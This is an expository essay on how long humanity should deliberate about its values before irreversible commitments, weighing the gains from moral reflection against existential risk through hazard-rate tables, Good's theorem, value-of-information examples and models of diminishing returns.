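# How Long to Deliberate About Values When Catastrophe Could Strike First

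## The question of how long to deliberate

Humanity may one day make irreversible decisions about its future, such as how to settle other star systems or what goals to give very powerful AI systems. The quality of these decisions depends on the values behind them, and people in the past have been very confident in values that now look appalling. Some philosophers therefore propose a "long reflection", a long period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking any irreversible step.

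Deliberation takes time, however, and a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy a civilisation before it finishes deliberating. Choosing how long to deliberate is an example of what mathematicians call a stopping problem, in which someone watches a changing process and has to pick when to act. A forester deciding when to cut a stand of trees faces the same kind of problem, since the timber gains value each year but a fire may destroy it first.

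### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts. Two people may agree on all the biology of a hen's pain and still disagree about how much that pain matters next to a human's. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the philosopher William MacAskill compares the two kinds of uncertainty. He says it would be irrational to drink a beer that has a 1 in 100 chance of being poisoned, because the poison would do far more harm than the beer would give pleasure. On moral questions, though, people pick a favourite theory, much as a football fan picks a team, and act as though it were certain. MacAskill would rather spread his confidence over several theories and choose the action that does best on balance, although he admits that comparing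 the stakes under rival theories is hard.

His evidence that people today are also wrong comes from history. Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* makes the same point about space settlers, who might have spread slavery across the galaxy a few hundred years ago or segregation sixty years ago, and might spread factory farming today. Past errors are good reason to think that some present values are mistaken, but they don't show which ones or how long it would take to find out.

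### Catastrophe, lock-in and security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the event that destroys this potential. The obvious form is extinction, for example through a pandemic. *What is existential security*, a post that collects and discusses Ord's passages on the subject, names two others, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes.

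Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or power become effectively permanent. In the Future of Life Institute's September 2018 podcast interview *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill gave the example of a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. Such a leap might give enormous power to very few people, whose particular preferences could then determine the very long-run future. He thought a leap that sudden was relatively unlikely. A choice can also become permanent for physical reasons. For example, a probe launched fast enough towards a distant galaxy will pass beyond the reach of anyone who later changes their mind.

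Lock-in is not necessarily a catastrophe, since good values could last just as long as bad ones. But locking in bad enough values would create the kind of inescapable dystopia Ord has in mind.

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. A civilisation that had closed the known routes to an engineered pandemic and had institutions able to deal with new dangers would be much nearer to it than one that had only avoided catastrophe by luck for a century. Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he considers an impossible and possibly counter-productive target.

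### The proposal and its suggested lengths

MacAskill's long reflection begins only after humanity has reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing. By then, people would have far more intelligence and technology than today. They would put off settling the stars or building civilisation to any one plan while perhaps ten billion of them worked on the question of what is valuable. He wants to keep as much open as possible, including the method of moral inquiry. In the meantime, humanity would commit only to things that look good on almost any view, such as a better understanding of the world and a greater ability to empathise. He does not count on agreement at the end. If some questions stay open, different parts of civilisation could pursue different goals.

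In the second interview, he said AI systems could help with this by supplying arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to simply tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options.

Ord describes three phases for humanity: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving its potential. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue during the reflection, which he compares to the Renaissance. He thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold and possibly irreversible action, but they don't need to settle every question first.

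The suggested lengths differ by a factor of thousands. "Tens of thousands of years" goes back to a January 2018 interview in which MacAskill also speaks of 10,000 years. Wiblin and Harris wrote of hundreds or thousands of years in their introduction to it. *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, repeats "perhaps tens of thousands of years", citing that interview, and leaves open whether such a period would be warranted at all. The figure of "a million years or something" comes from MacAskill's September 2018 interview. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* also lists "thousands or millions of years", from a 2019 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, and "centuries (or more)", from Ord's book. More recent writers expect AI to shorten the work to a few years or even months.

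None of the original figures came from a model. Ord presents his as a guess. MacAskill based his on a comparison between civilisation and a person choosing a career. Wiblin suggested that such a person should think for at least a few minutes, or at least 0.1% of the whole time, and MacAskill replied that for a civilisation with a vast future, the equivalent of a few minutes is tens of thousands of years.

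The arithmetic behind this exchange is very loose. A working life is about 80,000 hours, so 0.1% of it is 80 hours, roughly a thousand times as long as five minutes. If the future lasted one billion years, a figure chosen only for illustration, reflecting for 0.1% of it would take a million years, while reflecting for the same share that five minutes is of a working life would take about a thousand years.

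His defence of the million years has the same form. The Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, and the stars will burn for perhaps a hundred trillion, so a million years is "very little time indeed". Whether it is short depends on which future it is compared with. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, note that humanity has a little over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. In that case, humanity would be extinct before a million-year reflection was finished.

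Reasoning from shares of time has a more serious weakness. The fact that 10,000 years is a tiny part of a billion has no bearing on what people would learn in those years or what might happen to them. MacAskill can set the danger aside because he assumes that humanity has already made itself safe. Without that assumption, 10,000 years is ample time for a catastrophe.

### The chance of surviving the wait

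The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe ends the deliberation, given that none has happened yet. If h stays at 0.1%, a civilisation survives one year with probability 0.999 and t years with probability 0.999^t. For any small constant h, the probability of surviving t years is approximately e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. After 1,000 years at 0.1%, ht equals 1 and the survival probability is e^(−1), or about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that a catastrophe happens within those 1,000 years and the deliberation achieves nothing.

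The table applies the formula to three of the proposed lengths, using 300 years for "centuries". The hazard rates are illustrative, not estimates of the risk humanity faces.

| Constant hazard per year (illustrative) | Chance of surviving 300 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 74% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 37% | practically zero |
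| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

For a million-year reflection to have a 99% chance of reaching its end, the risk of catastrophe must be no higher than about 1 in 100 million a year. A reflection of three centuries would have the same chance even if the annual risk were thousands of times higher.

We have real evidence about one part of the hazard, natural risks. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has survived some 2,000 centuries of these risks, so they cannot be very large. If they had amounted to 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. We have no comparable record for nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, let alone for advanced AI.

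The hazard need not stay constant either. *What is existential security* quotes a calculation by Ord in which a steady risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%. These shrinking risks add up to only 10%, even over an endless future, whereas a constant risk keeps accumulating. Ord therefore insists that risk must stay low as well as be low. The post adds that a steady risk would also suffice if it were small enough, since a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

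### Committing or deliberating for another year

At each moment, humanity, or an AI acting for it, can either commit or deliberate for another year. Committing means acting on the values it holds at that time in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. If it deliberates and no catastrophe intervenes, it faces the same choice again a year later. The stopping time, t*, is the moment at which committing has better expected results than deliberating further. It depends on four quantities.

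Let V(t), the value of commitment, be how good the future would be if humanity fixed its values at time t, as a share of the best achievable future. The gain from another year of deliberation is the amount by which V rises over that year, which could be close to zero or even negative. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk, in which case a society that has been lucky so far could lose its gains by reflecting for another thousand years. MacAskill answered that it is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. The Global Priorities Institute raises a related worry about leaving decisions to later generations, who will be better informed but may not share the values of the people who deferred to them.

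The next factor is the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in each year of delay, which puts all of the future's value at risk. Even without a catastrophe, delay uses up resources, because stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach. The resource-loss rate, λ, is the fraction of reachable cosmic resources permanently lost with each year of delay.

The remaining quantity is the harm of a mistaken commitment, measured by the moral shortfall, 1 − V(t), which is the share of achievable value that humanity loses by fixing the wrong values. MacAskill suspects that this share could be very large even when the error looks small. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences and those who want to produce pleasant experiences recommend much the same things today, because what people want is mostly what makes them feel good. With the technology to arrange matter at will, the two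 groups might build quite different worlds. *For A Deep Reflection* gives a starker example from population ethics. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the best world might hold enormous numbers of barely happy minds. On critical-level views, which count a life as a benefit only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, that same world could be worse than nothing, so V(t) can be negative.

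To avoid counting bad lock-in twice, we count the loss as part of the hazard if a dictator seizes the world while everyone else is still deliberating, and as part of the moral shortfall if humanity deliberates and then commits to values that turn out to be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that committing today would secure 60% of the best achievable future, that another century of deliberation would raise this to 63%, and that the loss of resources from waiting is negligible. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the century, so waiting has an expected value of 0.63 × 0.90, or about 57%, and committing now is better. If the hazard is 0.01% a year, the chance of survival is 99%, so waiting has an expected value of about 62% and is better than committing now. A general formula for t* needs a further assumption about how the gains from deliberation shrink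 as it goes on.

### The best length and the enforceable length

The discussion so far has assumed a single chooser who can make everybody wait, but MacAskill himself doubted that anyone could. In 2018 he declined to give a probability for the long reflection but thought it "very unlikely" to happen. Economics, technology and chance have shaped history at least as much as moral argument has, and careful coordination among billions of people is rare, though he cited the eradication of smallpox as an example. Critics such as Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and the economist Robin Hanson doubt that humanity could even begin the long reflection without first making the irreversible decisions it was meant to postpone.

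A thousand years could be the best length of deliberation even if it is unachievable, just as a patient may need six months of rest even if their employer allows only two weeks. Enforcement still affects the best length indirectly, through the hazard rate h. If any group with a rocket or a powerful AI can commit on everyone's behalf while the rest are still debating, the chance that some group does so counts towards h, and a higher h is normally a reason to stop sooner. Strict enforcement might reduce that chance, but a world government strong enough to hold everyone back could itself become permanent, and that risk also counts towards h.

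## What further deliberation is worth

A civilisation that deliberates for another century takes on risk and loses resources. In return it gets whatever the century adds to V, the value of commitment. Longer thought leads to better choices only under certain conditions, which decision theorists worked out first for ordinary facts and later for moral questions.

### The price of a forecast

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces the subject with Jonny, an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He would take $50 there on a sunny day and nothing on a rainy day. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so the stall has an expected profit of $15 (half of $40, minus half of $10), and he should reserve it. With a perfect forecast, he would reserve it only for sunny days, and his expected profit would rise to $20 (half of $40). He should therefore pay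 up to $5 for the forecast.

The whole $5 comes from the chance that the forecast will change his mind. If he were going to reserve the stall whatever he heard, the forecast would be worth nothing to him. A forecast that is right 90% of the time would still change his mind, though sometimes wrongly, and is worth $2.50.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent should expect to do at least as well by getting free information before choosing as by choosing at once. The agent should expect to do strictly better if there is any chance that the information will affect the choice.

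Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise the nation's total income and has to pick one tax regime for the whole country. If it could pick a regime for each state separately, it could give every state the one that works best there. No state would then do worse than under the single national regime, so the national total could not be lower. In Good's theorem the possible findings take the place of the states. An agent who chooses after learning can pick the best act for each finding, whereas an agent who chooses now has to pick one act for all of them. If P(e) is the chance of finding e and U(a, e) is the expected value of act a given that finding, the comparison is

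Σ P(e) · max U(a, e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · U(a, e),

where each maximum is over the available acts and each sum is over the possible findings.

In Good's theorem, "free" means without loss of any kind, including time and opportunities. Deliberating in a dangerous world is not free, so the theorem covers only the benefit, and the losses from waiting must still be subtracted.

Skyrms identifies other assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that getting the information doesn't change the thing the decision is about. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A worldwide moral debate that set off a war would violate the same assumption. Another is that the agent is sure it will respond rationally to what it learns. If a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of the evidence, he has no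 reason to look at the evidence.

Good's theorem also depends on the decision theory behind it. Skyrms shows that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which favors acts that are signs of good outcomes. In Skyrms's example, a version of Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Followers of Jeffrey's theory take the closed box alone. If she offers them a free look inside first, they should refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

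Ahmed and Salow have a stranger counterexample. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and you can tell its position only to within one step. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or a similar bet on even. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. This happens because you cannot tell exactly what evidence you have received. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that other philosophers dispute this description. Still, people reflecting on their moral intuitions may well be worse at judging what they have learned than people glancing at a clock.

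The most useful part of Skyrms's paper for moral deliberation extends the theorem to cases where somebody just thinks, with no new evidence from outside. The theorem still holds if the thinker regards the coming change of mind as learning. This means that if you suppose you will end up 70% confident in some claim, then on that supposition you should be 70% confident in it now. Someone who expects propaganda to wear them down does not meet this condition. Neither does a society whose values merely drift, because knowing where they will have drifted in a thousand years would give it no reason to change its mind today. The case for waiting therefore depends on MacAskill's claim that moral progress is not a random walk.

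### Moral information

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same reasoning to ethics. They define "moral information" as anything that should change a person's confidence in at least one fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. Its value is the expected value of deciding with it minus the expected value of deciding without it.

In their first example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The money would buy 100,000 years of healthy human life if she gave it to a malaria charity, or move 380 million hens into cage-free barns if she gave it to a campaign against battery cages. She is 99% sure that moving the hens does them no good that matters morally. She gives a 1% chance that each hen's improvement matters a hundredth as much as a year of healthy human life, which would make the campaign worth 3.8 million such years. The campaign's expected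 value is 1% of that, or 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity.

If she could learn for certain which view was right, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the campaign and gaining 3.7 million years of healthy life. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years of healthy life, which would cost $3.7 million through the malaria charity. If her budget is fixed, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out.

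Moral philosophy doesn't provide certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for less reliable inquiry. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, she should spend up to 18.5% of her budget on the inquiry. If it is right 75% of the time, the figure is 2.9%. On their numbers, the figure reaches zero at a reliability of about 73%, because below that even an answer in favour of the hens would not change her decision. Moral inquiry that is better than random can therefore be worthless to someone who starts out confident enough.

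Their second example is closer to the problem of waiting because it involves giving up time. Sophie could work for a charity and save 100 strangers' lives, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, each by 30% of the value of saving a life. She is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they matter equally. If a stranger's life counts as 1 unit on the family-first view, the law career is worth 660 units and the charity career has an expected value of 595. Knowing for certain which view is right would add 467 units to the 660 she can otherwise expect. She should be willing to give up as much as 41% of a forty-year career, a little over sixteen years, to find out.

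Sixteen years is the most time she should be willing to give up for study, not the length they recommend. She might learn most of what she needs in the first few years, and further study would then not be worth the time. They also point out that people often do their most valuable work late in a career, and that she could lose options by studying for too long.

It is much harder to say how reliable moral inquiry is. They suggest looking at how often, and by how much, past study has changed one's views. They report Christian Tarsney's objection that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. They accept that people often over-react to new moral arguments, but reply that self-serving bias and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Civilisation has only one history to go by, and it would have to use its current values to judge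 which past changes were improvements.

Good's result for facts may not extend to morals under every way of handling moral uncertainty. His proof still works if an agent can put all the moral views it takes seriously on one scale and maximise expected value, treating those views as further unknown facts. But Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds that a general principle that learning normative truths is useful is inconsistent with the same principle for empirical truths.

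### Two value systems, one choice

In a simple example with invented numbers, a civilisation thinks two value systems are equally likely to be right. Fixing the right one would be worth 1 and fixing the wrong one 0.2. If it commits now, it can only guess, so the expected value is 0.6. If deliberation would identify the right system for certain, committing afterwards would be worth 1, while a catastrophe during the deliberation would be worth 0. Deliberating is then better than committing now if the chance of survival is above 60%, so the civilisation should accept up to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

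If deliberation picks the right system only 80% of the time, its result is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The civilisation then needs a survival chance of at least 0.6/0.84, or about 71%, so the limit falls to about 29%. In general, the largest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the value of committing now to the value of committing after deliberation. The same formula gives the foundation's 27% and Sophie's 41%, because losing a share of a budget or a career lowers expected value as much as losing the same share of one's chance of survival.

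| Accuracy of deliberation (illustrative) | Value if the civilisation survives | Largest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a guess) | 0.60 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.68 | 12% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 35% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 40% |

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 40% after about 510 years and 29% after about 340. Like Sophie's sixteen years, these are the longest waits that could be worth it, and the best wait may be much shorter.

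The limits depend heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If the wrong system were worth 0.9, committing now would be worth 0.95, and even perfect deliberation would justify at most a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the wrong system were worth −1, committing now would be worth 0, the same as a catastrophe, and perfect deliberation would justify any risk short of certain catastrophe.

The risk worth taking to deliberate also depends on how confident the civilisation is at the start. If it is 90% confident in one of the systems, then under the original payoffs committing now is worth 0.92, and perfect deliberation justifies a risk of only 8%. Deliberation with 80% accuracy justifies none, because a result against the favoured system would still leave it 69% likely to be right. A society as sure as Aristotle was that slavery was right would have calculated that it had very little to gain from deliberating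 about it. The calculation is only as reliable as the initial confidence, and the history of moral error suggests that people are usually too confident.

Finally, the civilisation may have more than two choices. Suppose that some compromise would be worth 0.9 whichever system is right. Since the civilisation could commit to the compromise now, perfect deliberation would justify only a 10% risk of catastrophe. Deliberation that is 80% accurate would again be worth nothing, since acting on its result is worth 0.84, less than the compromise. But somebody has to think of the compromise first, and finding new options is a large part of deliberation.

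### Splitting an option into finer ones

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model this second kind of progress. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first each sees only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. Then they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Sharing the orange" had covered several arrangements, and one of them gives both people what they want.

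In the model, an agent first assigns a value to each of a set of coarse options. It then distinguishes two ways of carrying out one option, A, with values u₁ and u₂. London and Mohseni call this a refinement. The agent doesn't know beforehand which distinction it will find or what the two versions will be worth, so it has a probability distribution over the possible results. If simply choosing A would lead to the first version with probability q, then A is worth the average q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂.

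They put two conditions on the agent's expectations. The refinement reflection principle requires that

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where U₀(A) is the agent's present valuation of A and E stands for the expected value. In other words, the agent does not expect closer study to raise or lower its valuation of A on average. The other condition, refinement uncertainty, is that there is some chance that the two versions differ in value.

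By the paper's Theorem 4, refining the agent's best option, A, under these conditions strictly raises the expected value of its choice. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is strictly above it if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. Before refining A, the agent gets the weighted average of its two versions, but afterwards it can pick the better one. Since the two versions may differ in value, the expected value of the better one is greater than the expected average, which equals A's present value by the reflection principle.

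Suppose a civilisation's best option is to settle the nearby stars, which it values at 0.6. It expects to find two ways of doing this, which would be equally likely if it didn't choose between them. There is a 50% chance that both are worth 0.6 and a 50% chance that one is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4. The average is 0.6 in either case, as the reflection principle requires. After refining the option, the civilisation can choose the better way, so it can expect 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. It gains 0.1 without discovering that settlement in general is better than it had thought.

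London and Mohseni extend the result to bargaining between two parties. If there is any chance that the two care about different parts of what they are dividing, both expect to gain from refining it first. In the best case, where each cares only about the part the other doesn't want, both get twice as much as from an even split. This could matter a great deal to a civilisation that never reaches moral agreement.

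### Testing the assumptions

The reflection principle applies only if you trust your future judgement. If you do, and you expect to value an option less highly later, you should value it less highly now. London and Mohseni restrict their model to agents who are spelling out commitments they already hold, and set aside experiences that transform what a person cares about. A deliberation lasting centuries would fall outside this restriction, because new generations would carry it on and might replace their ancestors' commitments instead of making them more precise. By the ancestors' standards, the expected result could be worse than committing at once.

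Theorem 4 concerns the improvement an agent expects, while V(t) measures how good the future would actually be. Suppose both ways of settling the stars were really worth 0.6, and the valuations of 0.8 and 0.4 were errors. The civilisation would choose the version it valued at 0.8 and believe it had gained 0.2, but it would have gained nothing. Choosing the option that looks best tends to favour options that have been overvalued, so the gain is real only if the refined valuations already allow for this.

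The agent must also be able to choose between the refined options. London and Mohseni build this into the proof by adding both versions to the list of available acts. They recognise that an agent may imagine finer distinctions than it can control. If humanity learned that one way of settling the stars was much better than another, but competition between settlers decided which one happened, settlement would still be worth 0.6. A civilisation with weak institutions may therefore miss much of the value of refinement.

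London and Mohseni also assume in Theorem 4 that refining has no cost. In a separate theorem with a fixed cost per refinement, the agent stops when the next expected gain is smaller than the cost, but they leave uncertain costs to future work. Their motto, "refine, then maximize", therefore holds without qualification only when refining has no cost. By the formula from the two-value example, an improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 justifies accepting at most a 14% chance of catastrophe.

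### Comparing gains across moral theories

All of these calculations need a common scale for comparing what is at stake under each value system. The two-value example stipulated that fixing the right system is worth 1 whichever system it is, so the two have equal amounts at stake. Suppose instead that ten times as much is at stake if the second system is right, so that fixing the second would then be worth 10 and fixing the first would be worth 2. If the civilisation commits now, it should choose the second system, which has an expected value of 5.1. Perfect deliberation would raise this to 5.5, and the acceptable risk would fall from 40% to about 7%. With 80% accuracy, the acceptable risk would fall to zero, because the higher stakes would make the second system the better choice even if deliberation favoured the first.

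Sophie's sixteen years depend on a similar choice. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that a benefit to her family has the same moral value on both views she considers. They could have held the value of a stranger's life constant instead, without changing how either view weighs strangers against family. Then the law career is worth 660 units on the family-first view and 6.6 on the impartial one, while the charity career is worth 100 on both. Perfect information would raise her expected value of 627 units by only about 4.7, so she should give up less than 1% of her career for it, or about three and a half months.

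Neither view settles which value she should hold constant, and many pairs of moral theories are harder to compare than these. A theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences may not specify any amount of happiness that matters as much as one lie. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use different rules for different cases. They recommend maximising expected value when theories measure how much better one option is than another and these differences can be compared across theories. When each theory has its own scale but the scales can't be compared, they first adjust the scales so that every theory's verdicts have the same spread. When theories only rank options, they use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many others it beats. These rules allow a decision, but the adjusted scales and voting scores are products of the method, so a risk limit calculated from them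 would also be a product of the method.

London and Mohseni offer a partial way round the problem. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may refine an option and find a version of it that does better than every alternative on both. They can then choose it without deciding how to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove in their Theorem 9 that this happens with some positive probability, provided that the agent's uncertainty leaves room for it. The theorem puts no lower bound on that probability, so it could be tiny. A civilisation deciding whether to risk a catastrophe for such a discovery would still need to know how likely the discovery was.

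### An estimate for reflection against AI safety

*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (Arel, 2025) tries to quantify the value of reflection. Arel uses "Optimal Reflection" to mean whatever process of thinking through humanity's future has the highest expected value, and the long reflection is one candidate. The essay compares extra work on bringing about such a process with extra work on AI safety, which stands in for preventing extinction in general. In Arel's preliminary model, the work on reflection is "plausibly five times" as valuable as the work on AI safety.

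Arel also describes a case in which work on security against extinction and work on reflection are equally valuable. In this case, humanity has a 44% chance of becoming secure against extinction and a 33% chance of reflecting successfully, successful reflection makes the future ten times as good, and progress is equally easy on both. A simple reconstruction reproduces these figures. Let E be the chance of security and R the chance of successful reflection given security, and let a secure future be worth 1 without successful reflection and 10 with it. The expected value is then E × (1 + 9R). Raising E by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 + 9R), and raising R by one point adds 0.01 × 9E. Both equal 0.04 when E is 4/9 and R is 1/3.

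The reconstruction also explains a result that Arel finds surprising. If successful reflection made the future infinitely better instead of ten times better, work on reflection would still be only 4/3 as valuable as work on safety. A civilisation has to survive in order to reflect, so raising the value of reflection also raises the value of survival. At these probabilities, higher stakes alone could not produce a factor of five, and most of it would have to come from reflection being easier to advance.

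Arel treats this as the deciding factor, mainly on the grounds that Optimal Reflection is neglected. By the essay's very rough count, about 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on Optimal Reflection, so Arel argues that the easiest and most informative projects in the smaller field are still undone. If progress in each field grew with the logarithm of its workforce, an extra person would add twelve times as much to a field of 100 as to an equally tractable field of 1,200. But people may neglect a problem because it is hard, and a headcount is no evidence that these two fields are equally tractable. Arel concedes that winning over decision-makers may be the biggest obstacle and that AI safety has more concrete proposals to offer them.

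Arel posted the essay with a request for reviewers and the disclaimer "I do not endorse any of the conclusions at present", so the factor of five is a provisional figure from an unreviewed model. The model assumes the tenfold improvement. For the break-even comparison, Arel also assumes that reflection does not significantly increase the risk of extinction, which leaves out the main danger of a long wait.

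## How quickly deliberation improves values

The examples so far have treated deliberation as a single step, after which a civilisation has an answer of some accuracy and commits to it. In practice, deliberation would continue year after year, and people would have to keep judging how much another year would add to V, the value of commitment. The yearly gain will probably shrink (diminishing returns), because people tend to find the most obvious errors first and each correction leaves less to gain.

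How long a civilisation should deliberate depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. Committing to its values after a century loses little if it has corrected nearly every serious error by then, but a great deal if it would still be making discoveries as important as the wrongness of slavery after a thousand years.

### Refining until the next gain is too small

In London and Mohseni's model, an agent refines its options by splitting coarse ones into finer ones. They call returns "vanishing" if the expected gain from refining shrinks with each refinement, is never negative, and approaches zero. By Theorem 7, if returns are vanishing and each refinement has a fixed cost, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is less than that cost. If the first expected gain is already less, the agent should not refine at all.

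The proof relies on the gains from refinement always falling. Once one gain is smaller than the loss from delay, all later gains are too, so continuing is never worthwhile. Until then, the gain from each refinement is at least as large as the loss. Economists' models of search, such as those of a shopper comparing prices, lead to similar rules.

The table gives two invented sequences of gains, both with vanishing returns, for a civilisation that starts with V at 60%. The gains are in percentage points of the best achievable future. In the slower sequence, the nth gain is 10 divided by n.

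| Refinement | Gain, halving sequence | Gain, slower sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 5 | 5 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 4th | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 6th | 0.3 | 1.7 |

If each refinement also loses the civilisation 2 points, it should make three refinements on the halving sequence, for a net gain of 11.5 points, and five on the slower one, for a net gain of about 12.8. If each refinement loses it only 0.5 points, it should make five on the halving sequence and twenty on the slower one. But the first two gains are the same in both sequences, so after two refinements the civilisation couldn't tell which sequence it was on.

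The gains in the halving sequence add up to only 20 points, so V would never rise above 80%. Vanishing returns may therefore mean that a civilisation has found the right values, or only that it has run out of ideas. By the 31st refinement, the gains in the slower sequence would total more than the 40 points available, so they would have to shrink faster at some stage.

Theorem 7 relies on each refinement bringing no more than the one before. Suppose the next three refinements would bring 5 points, 1 point and 20 points, and the delay for each carries an expected loss of 2 points. Under the rule, the civilisation would stop after the first, because the second brings less than the expected loss, and it would miss the 20 points from the third. Moral inquiry could easily go like this, with decades of unrewarding work before an important idea. Treating the loss as fixed is also a simplification,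 because a catastrophe takes away everything gained so far, so a year's delay puts more at risk as V rises.

### An exponential curve and a power law

To calculate a stopping time in years, we need to express V as a function of time. Two simple curves cover a wide range of possibilities. Both are illustrative assumptions about how moral deliberation progresses.

On the exponential curve, the moral shortfall shrinks by the same proportion every year:

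1 − V(t) = S₀ · e^(−kt),

where S₀ is the shortfall at the start and k is the learning rate. If k is 1% a year, the shortfall halves about every 69 years.

On the power-law curve, the proportional rate of improvement itself declines:

1 − V(t) = S₀ / (1 + t/T)^a.

T sets how long the early pace lasts, and a sets how steeply the shortfall declines afterwards. The shortfall shrinks at a yearly rate of a/(T + t). With a = 1 and T = 100 years, this rate starts at 1%, as in the exponential curve, but drops to 0.5% after a century. The shortfall halves in the first 100 years, takes another 200 years to halve again, and another 400 to halve a third time.

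The table compares the two curves for a starting shortfall of 40%, with every gain in percentage points.

| Years of deliberation | Shortfall, exponential | Shortfall, power law | Next year's gain, exponential | Next year's gain, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 14.7% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 2.0% | 10% | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 3.6% | 0.00002 | 0.003 |
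| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.4% | practically zero | 0.00004 |

For roughly the first 250 years, another year of deliberation gains more on the exponential curve. After that it gains more on the power law, and by year 1,000 it gains about 180 times as much. A slow curve makes the early years less productive and the late years more productive, so it is a reason to deliberate for longer only when the danger of waiting is low enough to make the late years worth waiting for.

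The two shapes might arise if the shortfall consists of many separate errors. If deliberation has the same 1% chance each year of correcting any remaining error, the expected shortfall follows the exponential curve. But errors probably differ in difficulty. People would correct the easy ones early, and progress would slow because the remaining ones are harder. If the yearly correction rates vary across errors in an exponential distribution with an average of 1%, the expected shortfall follows exactly the power law in the table. The power law seems the more natural guess for ethics, where some errors come from plain ignorance and others from assumptions that hardly anybody notices, but this is only an argument from plausibility.

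### Evidence about the shape

Early progress would hardly help tell the curves apart, because the shortfalls in the table differ by less than 0.2 percentage points after ten years. Nobody can measure a moral shortfall without already knowing the right values, either.

Extrapolating from early progress could also be badly misleading. Suppose that half of a 40% shortfall comes from easy errors, which deliberation corrects at 10% a year, and half from hard errors, which it corrects at 0.1% a year. After a decade, the shortfall would be about 27%. Someone who assumed that it would keep shrinking at the same proportional rate would expect a shortfall of less than 1% after a century. It would actually be about 18%, nearly all of it from hard errors.

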